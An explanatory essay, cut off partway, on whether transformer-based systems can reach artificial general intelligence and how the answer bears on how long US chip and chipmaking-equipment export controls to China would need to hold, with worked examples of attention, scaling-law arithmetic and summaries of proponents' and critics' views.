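# Whether the transformer is the route to artificial general intelligence, and how long export controls would have to hold

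## What the claim says and why it matters for export controls

The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and nearly all of today's leading AI models build on it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Some researchers and company leaders believe systems built on the transformer can reach AGI. Others think AGI needs a different design or way of learning.

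This technical dispute bears on US policy towards China. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them, in large part to keep a lead in AI. The restrictions cost American firms sales and give China a reason to build its own industry, so the case for them depends partly on how long they have to hold. People who expect AGI soon, from the present design and a great many chips, tend to answer that question differently from people who think the field still lacks a basic idea.

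### How a transformer works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens to translate English into German. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the paper's base version). It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence, since attention by itself ignores word order.

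The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The original transformer had six layers for reading the input and six for writing the output; most of today's language models keep only the output layers and use many more of them. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network (two matrix multiplications, with negative numbers set to zero in between) processes each position separately. The layer adds the result of each step to that step's input, so information from early layers survives into later ones.

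For attention, the model computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how much the first should draw on the second. The values carry the information that the model then mixes. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the length of a key vector. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. The division by √dₖ is there because dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors. Very large scores would push the softmax into a region where training hardly changes the weights at all.

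This example uses the three tokens "Mary", "thinks" and "she", with made-up four-dimensional vectors, so √dₖ is 2. The query of "she" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| thinks | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| she | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

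If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output at "she" is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or (0.91, 0.33). Most of that comes from "Mary", as it should for the pronoun. A real model runs several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel in every layer. Vaswani and colleagues used eight, each with its own learned weights, so that different heads can pick up different relations between words.

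In the half of the network that writes text, a mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. "Mary" can then draw only on itself, and "thinks" only on itself and "Mary". After the last layer, the model uses the vector at each position to predict the next token, assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary.

Training begins with that prediction. Suppose the text continues "Mary thinks she can", and the model gave "can" a probability of 0.25. The penalty is −ln 0.25, about 1.39, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly so that the probability would be higher next time. Because the mask hides the later tokens, a single pass over a passage yields a prediction at every position. The recurrent networks that led the field before 2017 had to step through a passage token by token. The transformer therefore suits hardware that runs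 many calculations in parallel, and Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. But attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the length of the text.

A later stage of training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of software, and a checker scores the result. Training then makes the token sequences that scored well more probable. Many models also learn this way to write out intermediate reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the launch page of the company's flagship model, credits the model to long work on pre-training (the next-token stage), reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model do what its users intend). Reinforcement learning changes the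 numbers inside the network but not the arrangement of its layers. Outsiders can't always check that arrangement. For example, OpenAI disclosed few details of how it built GPT-5.5, one of Astra's predecessors.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training ends. Anything the model learns during a conversation is held only in the text it is processing, and is lost when that text is removed unless other software saves it.

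### Four claims that people run together

"Transformers will get us to AGI" can mean at least four things.

- The present recipe, made larger, will reach AGI. The design and the training stay as they are, and the laboratories add data and chips.
- A language model with this architecture will reach AGI, though perhaps with a better way of training it on text.
- A transformer will reach AGI if it learns from other data or towards other objectives: from video or the movements of robots, for instance, or from reward for finishing long projects.
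- A transformer will reach AGI in combination with memory, tools and other programs.

The list runs from the narrowest claim to the widest, the sufficiency claim, which is that systems built on the transformer can reach AGI without a new core architecture. These systems could still use new data, new objectives and any amount of surrounding software, so someone can accept the claim without believing that making the models bigger is enough.

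Much of the public argument slides between these. A critic points to a weakness of models that learned from internet text and concludes that the transformer can't do the thing in question, when the fault might lie in the text or in the objective. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, is a useful case. Byrnes, who works on AI safety, doubts that large language models (LLMs) will ever transform the world, and one reason he gives is that reinforcement learning is central in the brain and was only a finishing step in the chatbots of 2023. That is an objection to a way of training. It tells against the architecture only with a further argument that a transformer couldn't learn in the other way. (Byrnes has further reasons, some of which he prefers not to publish.)

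Supporters also shift the claim, usually by crediting the model with what a larger system did. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments in which an AI agent has to explore and work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, the software that manages a model's context and memory during a task. That harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves the model's reasoning state from one request to the next. The weights were the same in both runs. OpenAI had already seen the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which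 no frontier model got past the first level with the official harness, while Sol solved all six levels once the software retained its reasoning and compacted its context.

The higher score counts as evidence for the sufficiency claim, because a harness is not a new core architecture, but it is much weaker evidence for the claim about the bare recipe. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd fairly objects to treating the surrounding software as a detail. He argues that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that even where they aren't, building the right scaffolding is a large part of the problem, so nobody has AGI until someone has built it.

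The breadth of the sufficiency claim also risks making it empty. "Other programs" could cover anything, including a second learning system that does all the difficult reasoning and uses a transformer only to phrase the result. The claim is meaningful only if the transformer still interprets the situation and chooses what to do. People who agree on every technical fact may still classify borderline cases differently, such as hybrid models that keep some attention layers and replace the rest with operations that need less compute.

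### What counts as AGI

Two groups of scholars looked at models of roughly the same generation and reached opposite verdicts.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this using ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test data. They weight each ability at 10% and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. A score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 57%. GPT-5's results are very uneven. It gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 points out of 10 for reasoning about novel problems, 4 for working memory, and none for storing new long-term memories. A model with the same zero for storage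 and full marks everywhere else would score 90%, which is still short of AGI.

In their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. Johnson, in the University of California's account of the essay, describes their three levels of evidence, which rise from adequate conversation to olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and then to revolutionary discoveries. Frontier models meet the lower two levels, and few humans meet the top one. Chen and colleagues conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, current models have it too. They also reject several common requirements, including perfection, a body and a humanlike way of thinking.

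The two groups largely agree about what the models can do. They disagree about whether the lasting storage of new experience is part of general intelligence or merely part of how humans happen to have it. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as one of the ten components of general intelligence. Chen and colleagues regard instant learning as an industry standard rather than a requirement for intelligence. The choice matters for the transformer because critics see its fixed weights as its weakness. Under the definition in *Nature*, transformers reached general intelligence some time ago, so the sufficiency claim is settled. Under the psychometric definition the claim remains open, and continual learning (lasting learning after training, without loss of what came before) is the capability to watch.

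*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates the stricter definition highly for precision but points out that it doesn't state whether prompted performance is enough. It is also unclear whether a system has stored a memory if a harness saves notes to a file and feeds them back the next week. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to test underlying abilities rather than results that a system could reach by compensating for a missing ability, which is a reason to doubt that it has.

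Defining AGI by the work it can do gives yet another result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) cites OpenAI's definition, "outperforming humans at most economically valuable work", and notes that the company left its own benchmark for such work out of the launch materials. Todd, writing in the months before Astra, asked whether one would hire an AI over a human for almost any job, and found that this test was clearly not met. The Next Web (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of Astra "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves. According to an account relayed by Siegler, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing. ARC Prize, whose test produced the most striking number in the launch, declined to call the model AGI.

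In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, argues that no single architectural advance can produce AGI, which would end the inquiry here. He defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. He lists 23 constraints on it, drawn from computing, anthropology, law and economics, and bases his conclusion on the claim that they don't reduce to one another. His argument doesn't establish that conclusion. If two sciences describe a thing in terms that don't translate, that shows something about explanation, but it doesn't rule out one method of training yielding a system that satisfies both descriptions. Human brains satisfy all 23 constraints with a single kind of organ.

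For export policy, the definition based on work is the most useful of these, because governments worry about what a rival could do with the system. It is also among the more demanding. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" means little without knowing which definition the forecaster used.

### Chip controls and equipment controls

"Export controls" covers two policies, which Smith (2026) distinguishes in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*. Chip controls prohibit the sale of finished AI chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, to China's AI industry. Equipment controls prohibit the sale of chipmaking machines to China's semiconductor manufacturers. The Dutch company ASML makes the best-known of these machines, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest features of advanced chips.

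Chip controls also affect AI laboratories sooner than equipment controls do. A laboratory that can't buy this year's chips is held back in its next models, while a ban on chipmaking machines reaches laboratories only some years later, when factories make fewer or worse chips. Smith finds that nearly all the debate in the United States is about chip controls, with very little about equipment controls. He thinks people argue about chip controls only because the equipment controls have succeeded. If China could make comparable chips at home, an American refusal to sell them would hardly matter.

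The dispute has already influenced policy. In December 2025, President Trump announced that his administration would license exports of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips, and officials from the previous administration protested loudly.

### From an architecture to a number of years

The argument that leads from the transformer to a policy has four premises.

1. Architecture: systems built on the transformer can reach AGI.
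2. Compute: reaching it this way takes computing power on a scale that China can't assemble without foreign chips.
3. Date: the necessary compute will exist within a few years, so AGI will come soon.
4. Duration: controls have to hold only until about then, and China won't reach chip parity (home-made AI chips comparable in quality and number to those of the US and its allies) before that.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four together about a 41% chance (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Critics of the controls often make the opposite argument, that transformers won't suffice, so AGI is far off, so China will have its own chips by then, so the controls give up revenue for nothing. That argument is no more reliable, because "if transformers suffice, AGI is near" doesn't imply that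 AGI is far off if they don't.

Byrnes disputes the compute premise. He thinks that with better algorithms the scale of GPT-4, or much less, would be plenty, partly because he estimates that a human brain does fewer calculations per second than one good graphics chip. If he is right, export controls on chips target the wrong thing, and a rival with a modest stock of chips and the right idea could win. Byrnes also says, about proposals to pause large training runs, that limits on scale push researchers towards better algorithms. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says something similar about China, where he finds researchers writing "extremely smart algorithms" because they are short of compute. No working system has yet confirmed Byrnes's estimate, so it casts doubt on the premise but doesn't refute it.

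Huang also disputes the premise by arguing that China can simply connect older chips in larger numbers. Smith, who says he can't judge the engineering, asks why AI companies would then pay Nvidia so much for new ones. It's a good question, but their willingness to pay shows only that newer chips are cheaper or faster for the job. A state that cares enough might accept the extra cost.

Scepticism about transformers is a weaker objection to the date premise than it might seem. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants that AGI may need another advance as large as the transformer. It estimates when one might come using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the best guide to how much longer something will last is how long it has lasted already. In one common form of the rule, the chance of a new advance within the next s years is s/(t + s), where t is the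 number of years since the last one. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of a comparable advance reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

This is a rule for people with almost no other information, and each figure is based on a single interval. A new architecture would also still have to be developed into AGI. The essay answers that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the chips are now in place. This answer works only if the new method runs well on the chips that laboratories have already bought. If it does, a new architecture might arrive late but mature quickly, and a large stock of chips would be useful whether or not transformers lead to AGI.

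The duration premise connects the argument to policy. An issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes the sceptical case that if the important advances take ten years or more, China will probably develop its own chip manufacturing in that time, and the controls may mainly reduce revenue for firms such as Nvidia and speed up China's push for self-sufficiency. The brief quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who expects China to win in the long term because of the restrictions "unless AI does something in the short-term". A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, draws the same inference in its title: if superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) isn't imminent, the administration may be right to loosen controls on advanced chips.

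However, the arrival of AGI may be the wrong endpoint for judging how long controls must hold. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who debated Huang, defends chip controls because he thinks the United States needs to stay ahead in capabilities that matter for security now, such as the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model. On that view, a lead of a year or two is valuable every year, whether or not AGI ever arrives. A late date for AGI also weakens the case for chip controls far more than the case for equipment controls, because equipment controls are meant to delay chip parity itself. ICLE notes that some observers doubt the chip controls but want the equipment controls tightened.

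## The case that transformers are enough

The best-known people who expect today's models to lead to AGI run the companies that build them. None of them has set out the whole argument in one place, so a reader has to assemble it from blog posts, essays and interviews. Some of it concerns the transformer, but more of it concerns scaling, which means adding data and compute to whatever network the laboratories use.

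### What Altman, Brockman and Amodei claimed

In *Reflections*, published in January, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2025) wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Time connects the phrase to OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. Altman did not claim that OpenAI had already built AGI, and when rumours spread that month that it had, he told fans to lower their expectations, as Fortune (2025) reported.

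The post names no architecture. The only technical development it mentions is the arrival of models that can do complex reasoning. Altman gave something closer to a reason a month later, in *Three Observations*, where he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources he lists are training compute, data and the compute spent on running the model. That is a claim about scaling, and it leaves room for a different network. (In 2026 Altman himself talked about a new architecture.)

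Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, comes closer to making a claim about architecture. In April 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, Sora, to concentrate on the GPT series, and Brockman described the two as different branches of a technology tree. But Sora was also a transformer, according to OpenAI's 2024 technical report. It was trained to remove noise from video, while GPT models are trained to predict the next token. So Brockman was choosing between two ways of training transformers, and his claim about language models is narrower than the claim that transformers are enough.

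Brockman's estimate that OpenAI is "70-80% there" comes from the same interview. Kantrowitz had asked whether he agreed with Jensen Huang that AGI already existed. Brockman replied that the models were superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some very basic ones. He said that deciding where to draw the line was more a feeling than a science, and that he was using a personal definition. He expected AGI within a couple of years, meaning a system that could handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. The percentage is therefore a personal judgment and doesn't show how much work remains. He went further at Astra's launch in September.

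Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for days or weeks and runs in millions of copies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes this model as "likely similar to today's LLMs in form", though it might have a different architecture, combine several models or learn in another way. He expects AI to be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if the present trend continues, but he says that it may not. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a year or two more of the same scaling would probably be enough.

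Amodei explained the belief behind this to Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He has held it since 2017, when he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever new methods matter little, and he listed about seven things that do: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and two factors that keep the numbers inside the network stable. Architecture isn't on the list, although the last two factors arguably cover some of it, since parts of the transformer's design keep a very deep network trainable. A design that couldn't absorb more compute would also fail Amodei's own test. He puts the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%.

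Someone could therefore accept everything Altman and Amodei say and still expect a different network to reach artificial general intelligence. Their argument involves the transformer because laboratories are scaling it now. If methods matter as little as Amodei thinks, the transformer should be enough.

### One design for many kinds of data

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer for translation, but very little of it is specific to language, and it can process anything that engineers can turn into a sequence of vectors. The Vision Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each square much as a language model treats a token. Other systems feed the transformer short slices of sound, or a robot's joint positions at successive moments. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a single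 transformer called Gato that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm, using the same weights for every task.

Before the transformer, researchers tended to use a different design for each problem. The blog post *Is Transformers AGI's Occum Razor?* is skeptical that transformers are enough, but it says that convolutional networks, which borrowed from the visual cortex, dominated image recognition until the Vision Transformer outperformed them. Brockman told Kantrowitz that speech, images and text now all fit in "one technological envelope", and that OpenAI kept investing in image generation because it runs on the GPT architecture. It would be odd for one design to do so well in so many domains if general intelligence needed a separate design for each.

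It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the transformer. When Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe who hosts a podcast, asked Brockman why language, image and speech models had all started working at once, Brockman credited deep learning in general. He recalled that sceptics had said it would never manage machine translation, and that great results followed in 2014. That run of successes began before the transformer existed, and it could continue under another architecture.

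A transformer that can handle a kind of data may still handle it poorly. Brockman says robotics is still partly in the research phase. OpenAI has moved its Sora research to robotics, and that work belongs to the branch of research the company isn't betting on.

### What the scaling formula predicts

The most influential statement of the case for scale is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back. General methods that used more computation, above all search and learning, eventually worked better. For instance, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied more on massive search than on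 human ideas about chess.

The essay supports Amodei's view that cleverness matters less than compute, but it doesn't recommend the transformer or any other particular network. Sutton himself doesn't think language models are the answer. R&D World reports that he publicly saluted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for arguing the limitations of LLMs "again and again". Supporters of the transformer who cite the essay have to explain why Sutton reads it differently.

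For language models there is something more exact than a lesson. In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Amodei showed that a model's loss, the average penalty on the next token, falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data and the compute grow. In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula:

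L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's finite size and the loss added by finite data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

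Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Nᵃ is about 4,868, so the size term is 406.4/4,868, or 0.0835. Dᵇ is about 2,517, so the data term is 0.1632. Adding both terms to the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94.

In 2024 Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit. They recovered the data points from one of the paper's charts and found that the published constants matched them badly. Their corrected values were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla and to a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

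| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6900 | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.9367 |
| 2022 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.6900 | 0.0382 | 0.0856 | 1.8138 |
| 2024 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 2024 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the larger model needs about a hundred times as much. With the 2022 constants, the loss falls by 0.12, which raises the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the correct next token from 14.4% to 16.3%. With the corrected constants, the loss falls by only 0.09. The correction kept the shape of the curve but changed its floor and the size of the gains, so the constants are less settled than some people assume.

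These figures describe past results for one mixture of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, and they cover only the first stage of training. Patel pointed out to Amodei that nobody has published an equivalent law for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees the same regularity there across a wide variety of tasks, and that other companies have reported mathematics contest scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time.

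### From lower loss to general ability

The formula has no term for intelligence, so a supporter arguing from a loss of 1.81 to AGI also needs to show how the loss relates to what the model can do.

There is good evidence that models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Chinchilla used about as much training compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that was four times larger but trained on much less text. The 2022 formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99, only 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests, and by more than seven percentage points on a collection of exam questions.

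But the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or arbitrary. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and that training raises the model's probability of getting it right from 1% to 90%. That would lower the average loss by only ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045, which would hardly show on the curve. Conversely, the whole fall of 0.12 in the table could come from better guesses about phrasing and trivia, with no improvement in reasoning. So someone who could predict the loss exactly still wouldn't know which abilities the model would have.

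Amodei gave Patel an example of lower loss that didn't generalise. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and models that got better at that kind of text didn't get much better at other kinds. Generalisation began with GPT-2, when the training text came from all over the internet. This is why his list includes breadth of data. The formula alone isn't a reason to expect general ability, since loss can also fall smoothly on a narrow collection.

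Altman and Amodei disagree about the shape of the second relation. Altman describes it as logarithmic, with every tenfold increase in resources adding the same amount of intelligence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with computing power. The Chinchilla formula matches neither description. With the 2022 constants, the first tenfold increase in parameters and data lowers the loss by 0.12 and the next by 0.06, so the gains shrink as the loss approaches a floor. The two men may be measuring different things, perhaps test scores for Altman and the length or value of finished work for Amodei. If so, each needs his own evidence, because the fame of the original scaling laws doesn't support either claim.

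Lockwood, commenting on Amodei's essay, compares this widening of the term to the way people kept reinterpreting Moore's Law, the rule about the growing number of transistors on a chip, so that it would still hold. The comparison seems right about the wording, but the progress Amodei describes might still be real. The evidence for it would then be the record of what models have learned to do, which is a separate and probably better argument that transformers are enough.

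### Old barriers, and additions around the model

Many failures that critics took for permanent went away without any announced change of architecture. Amodei writes that three years before his essay, AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code, and that models are now starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. He exaggerates the starting point, since the chatbots of early 2023 could write short programs. Much of the improvement came from chains of thought and reinforcement learning.

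Brockman gives a more detailed case. He says OpenAI's models used to win programming competitions but do poorly on real software, because they had never worked with a company's messy code. Around the middle of 2025, a team listed the gaps and built practice environments that included messy code and odd interruptions. He estimates that the December 2025 releases raised the share of a person's tasks that the AI could do from about 20% to about 80%. He also credits better pre-training, but didn't mention a new architecture.

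Patel sees the same facts as a bad sign. If a laboratory has to build one environment to teach a model Slack and another to teach it a web browser, perhaps the model can't learn such tools on the job. Amodei answers that the environments aren't meant to cover every skill, any more than the pre-training text covers every sentence. He remembers giving GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. He expects reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks to produce untaught skills too.

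This case depends heavily on whether models that improve at tasks with checkable results also improve at tasks without them. Amodei says he already sees this happening to a substantial degree, but he admits some doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel.

Supporters don't need the network to do everything alone. Software around it, called a harness, can save notes, retrieve documents and run programs. Brockman told Kantrowitz that "it's no longer just about the model" and that the harness now matters as well, and OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 supports this. Amodei adds that models learn well from the material in their context, which can now hold a million tokens. That is roughly 750,000 words, which a person would need about fifty hours to read. It is plenty for a report or a codebase, but little compared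 with what a person takes in during a year in a job. Extending the context also takes much more computation, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the context's length. External notes take less, but the system has to predict what will be worth writing down.

### A transformer that finds its successor

Even if the critics are right that the transformer lacks something essential, its supporters argue that a transformer model could still lead to AGI if it were good enough at AI research to discover whatever is missing.

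Amodei writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code and speeds up work on the next models, and that the current generation may be one or two years from building the next one autonomously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the progress so far, from chatbots whose code snippets people copied by hand to agents that write and edit whole files. Brockman said OpenAI's planned automated researcher would do the full job of a research scientist "in silicon". When asked whether people would just tell it to go and find AGI, he agreed "to first order". In September 2026 OpenAI announced an earlier stage, a "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still choose the priorities.

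Strictly speaking, transformers are not enough under this argument. If a transformer discovers a different core architecture and that architecture becomes AGI, then AGI did need a new one. But even if something is missing, AGI may not be decades away, because AI might find the missing piece faster than human researchers would.

The obvious worry is that if transformers can't have original ideas, they may be unable to come up with the one that would fix this. Brockman himself compares them to a junior researcher, who goes down useless paths if left alone for too long.

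However, a search with a good test doesn't always need original insight. Vaswani and colleagues could judge the transformer by its translation scores after a few days of training. An automated researcher could try thousands of designs against tests like that one, and current models are best at this kind of checkable work. The search is harder when no short experiment reveals the missing ability. Testing whether a design learns from months of experience without forgetting, for example, requires giving it something like months of experience. A search that scored designs by their loss on ordinary text would miss that ability.

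The search would also use a lot of compute. Brockman says that dividing up OpenAI's supply is already painful, and thousands of automated experiments would compete for the same chips. This is another reason to expect a large stock of chips to matter even if the transformer is a dead end.

### Commercial interest, and what outsiders can check

All three men gain if people believe them. Altman, whose company depends on exponentially growing investment, also says in *Three Observations* that he sees no reason for it to stop soon. Brockman gave his estimate while promoting a new application and an unreleased model. Quartz read Amodei's essay as partly a "positioning statement". But the three have more at stake in continued spending on chips and data centres than in any one network design, so their interest is a stronger reason to discount their claims about scaling and dates than their claims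 about the transformer.

A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it. Amodei has warned about catastrophic risks from AI for years (Fortune, 2026), and his hypothesis about compute is older than his company. Supporters can also point out that outsiders can check the results, since any competent mathematician can check a proof and organisations such as ARC Prize run their own tests.

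This reply holds for finished results but is much weaker for the rest of the case. Amodei once predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He now says this happened at Anthropic and "at least at some places", and he agrees with Patel that the share of lines is a weak measure of productivity. Outsiders can't see how much AI speeds up research inside a laboratory or inspect Brockman's "line of sight" to better models. They also can't confirm that each barrier fell without a change to the network, which the argument about old barriers depends on.

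## The case that something else is needed

The best-known critics of this view agree that today's models lack something, but they disagree about what it is. They say little against the transformer itself. Most object to how laboratories train the models, or to the fact that the models stop learning when training ends, and several would keep transformers in the systems they want to build.

| Critic | What he thinks is missing | What he mainly objects to | Transformer in his alternative? |
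|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Prediction in an abstract space, and planning | Next-token training | Yes |
| Gary Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules | Any neural network used alone, and reliance on scale | Yes, as one part |
| Ben Goertzel | Several kinds of reasoning that share a memory | Any neural network used alone | Yes, as one part |
| Richard Sutton | Learning from experience | Next-token training and fixed weights | Possible |
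| Ilya Sutskever | Generalisation from few examples | Reliance on scale | Undisclosed |
| François Chollet | Efficient acquisition of new skills | Reliance on scale | Possible, to guide a search |
| Jerry Tworek | Learning from failure | Fixed weights, and the transformer too | His company hopes to replace it |

None of the critics can point to a scaling curve that has flattened. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an essay in the online publication Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and "just a hunch" that such a crude strategy can't be enough. The critics' case therefore depends on how the models learn.

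### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" in a lecture (Brown University, 2026). His new company, AMI Labs, had recently raised over $1 billion to build world models, which are learned models of how an environment changes.

LeCun accepts that LLMs hold a great deal of knowledge in text form, but he says they don't understand physical reality. In a debate covered by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind answered that a simple objective can produce complex results, as evolution shows, and that models trained to predict tokens solve olympiad problems absent from their training data. But people have written mathematics down very thoroughly, and LeCun is more concerned with what nobody writes down, such as how a cup moves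 when a hand pushes it.

A model could learn that from video by predicting every pixel of the next frame. LeCun thinks this is a mistake, because much of a scene is unpredictable in detail. Nobody can say where each leaf on a tree will be in a second's time. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains a network to predict a learned summary of the missing part of a video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper on which LeCun is an author, did it this way:

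1. The software cuts a clip into blocks that are two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, and treats each block as a token. A 16-frame clip of 256 by 256 pixels yields 2,048 tokens.
2. It hides some of the blocks, and an encoder turns each remaining block into a vector.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes those vectors together with markers for the hidden positions, and guesses the vector of each hidden block.
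4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, with nothing hidden. Its vectors are the targets.
5. The loss is the absolute difference between the guesses and the targets, for the hidden blocks only. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

If the encoder gave every clip the same vector, prediction would be perfect but the network would learn nothing. The copy in step 4 prevents this because training never adjusts it directly; its weights are a running average of the encoder's earlier weights.

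The encoder and predictor are both vision transformers. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes JEPA as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning, which is a change of training objective. The "architecture" in JEPA's name refers to how the networks are connected during training.

V-JEPA 2 learned nothing about the effects of its own actions from over a million hours of internet video. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, another transformer, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, uses the current frame, the arm's position and a proposed movement to predict the summary of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. To plan, the software encodes a photograph of the goal and samples 800 possible movements. It finds the movements whose predicted results come closest to the goal, samples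 again around those, and repeats this ten times. The arm then makes one movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

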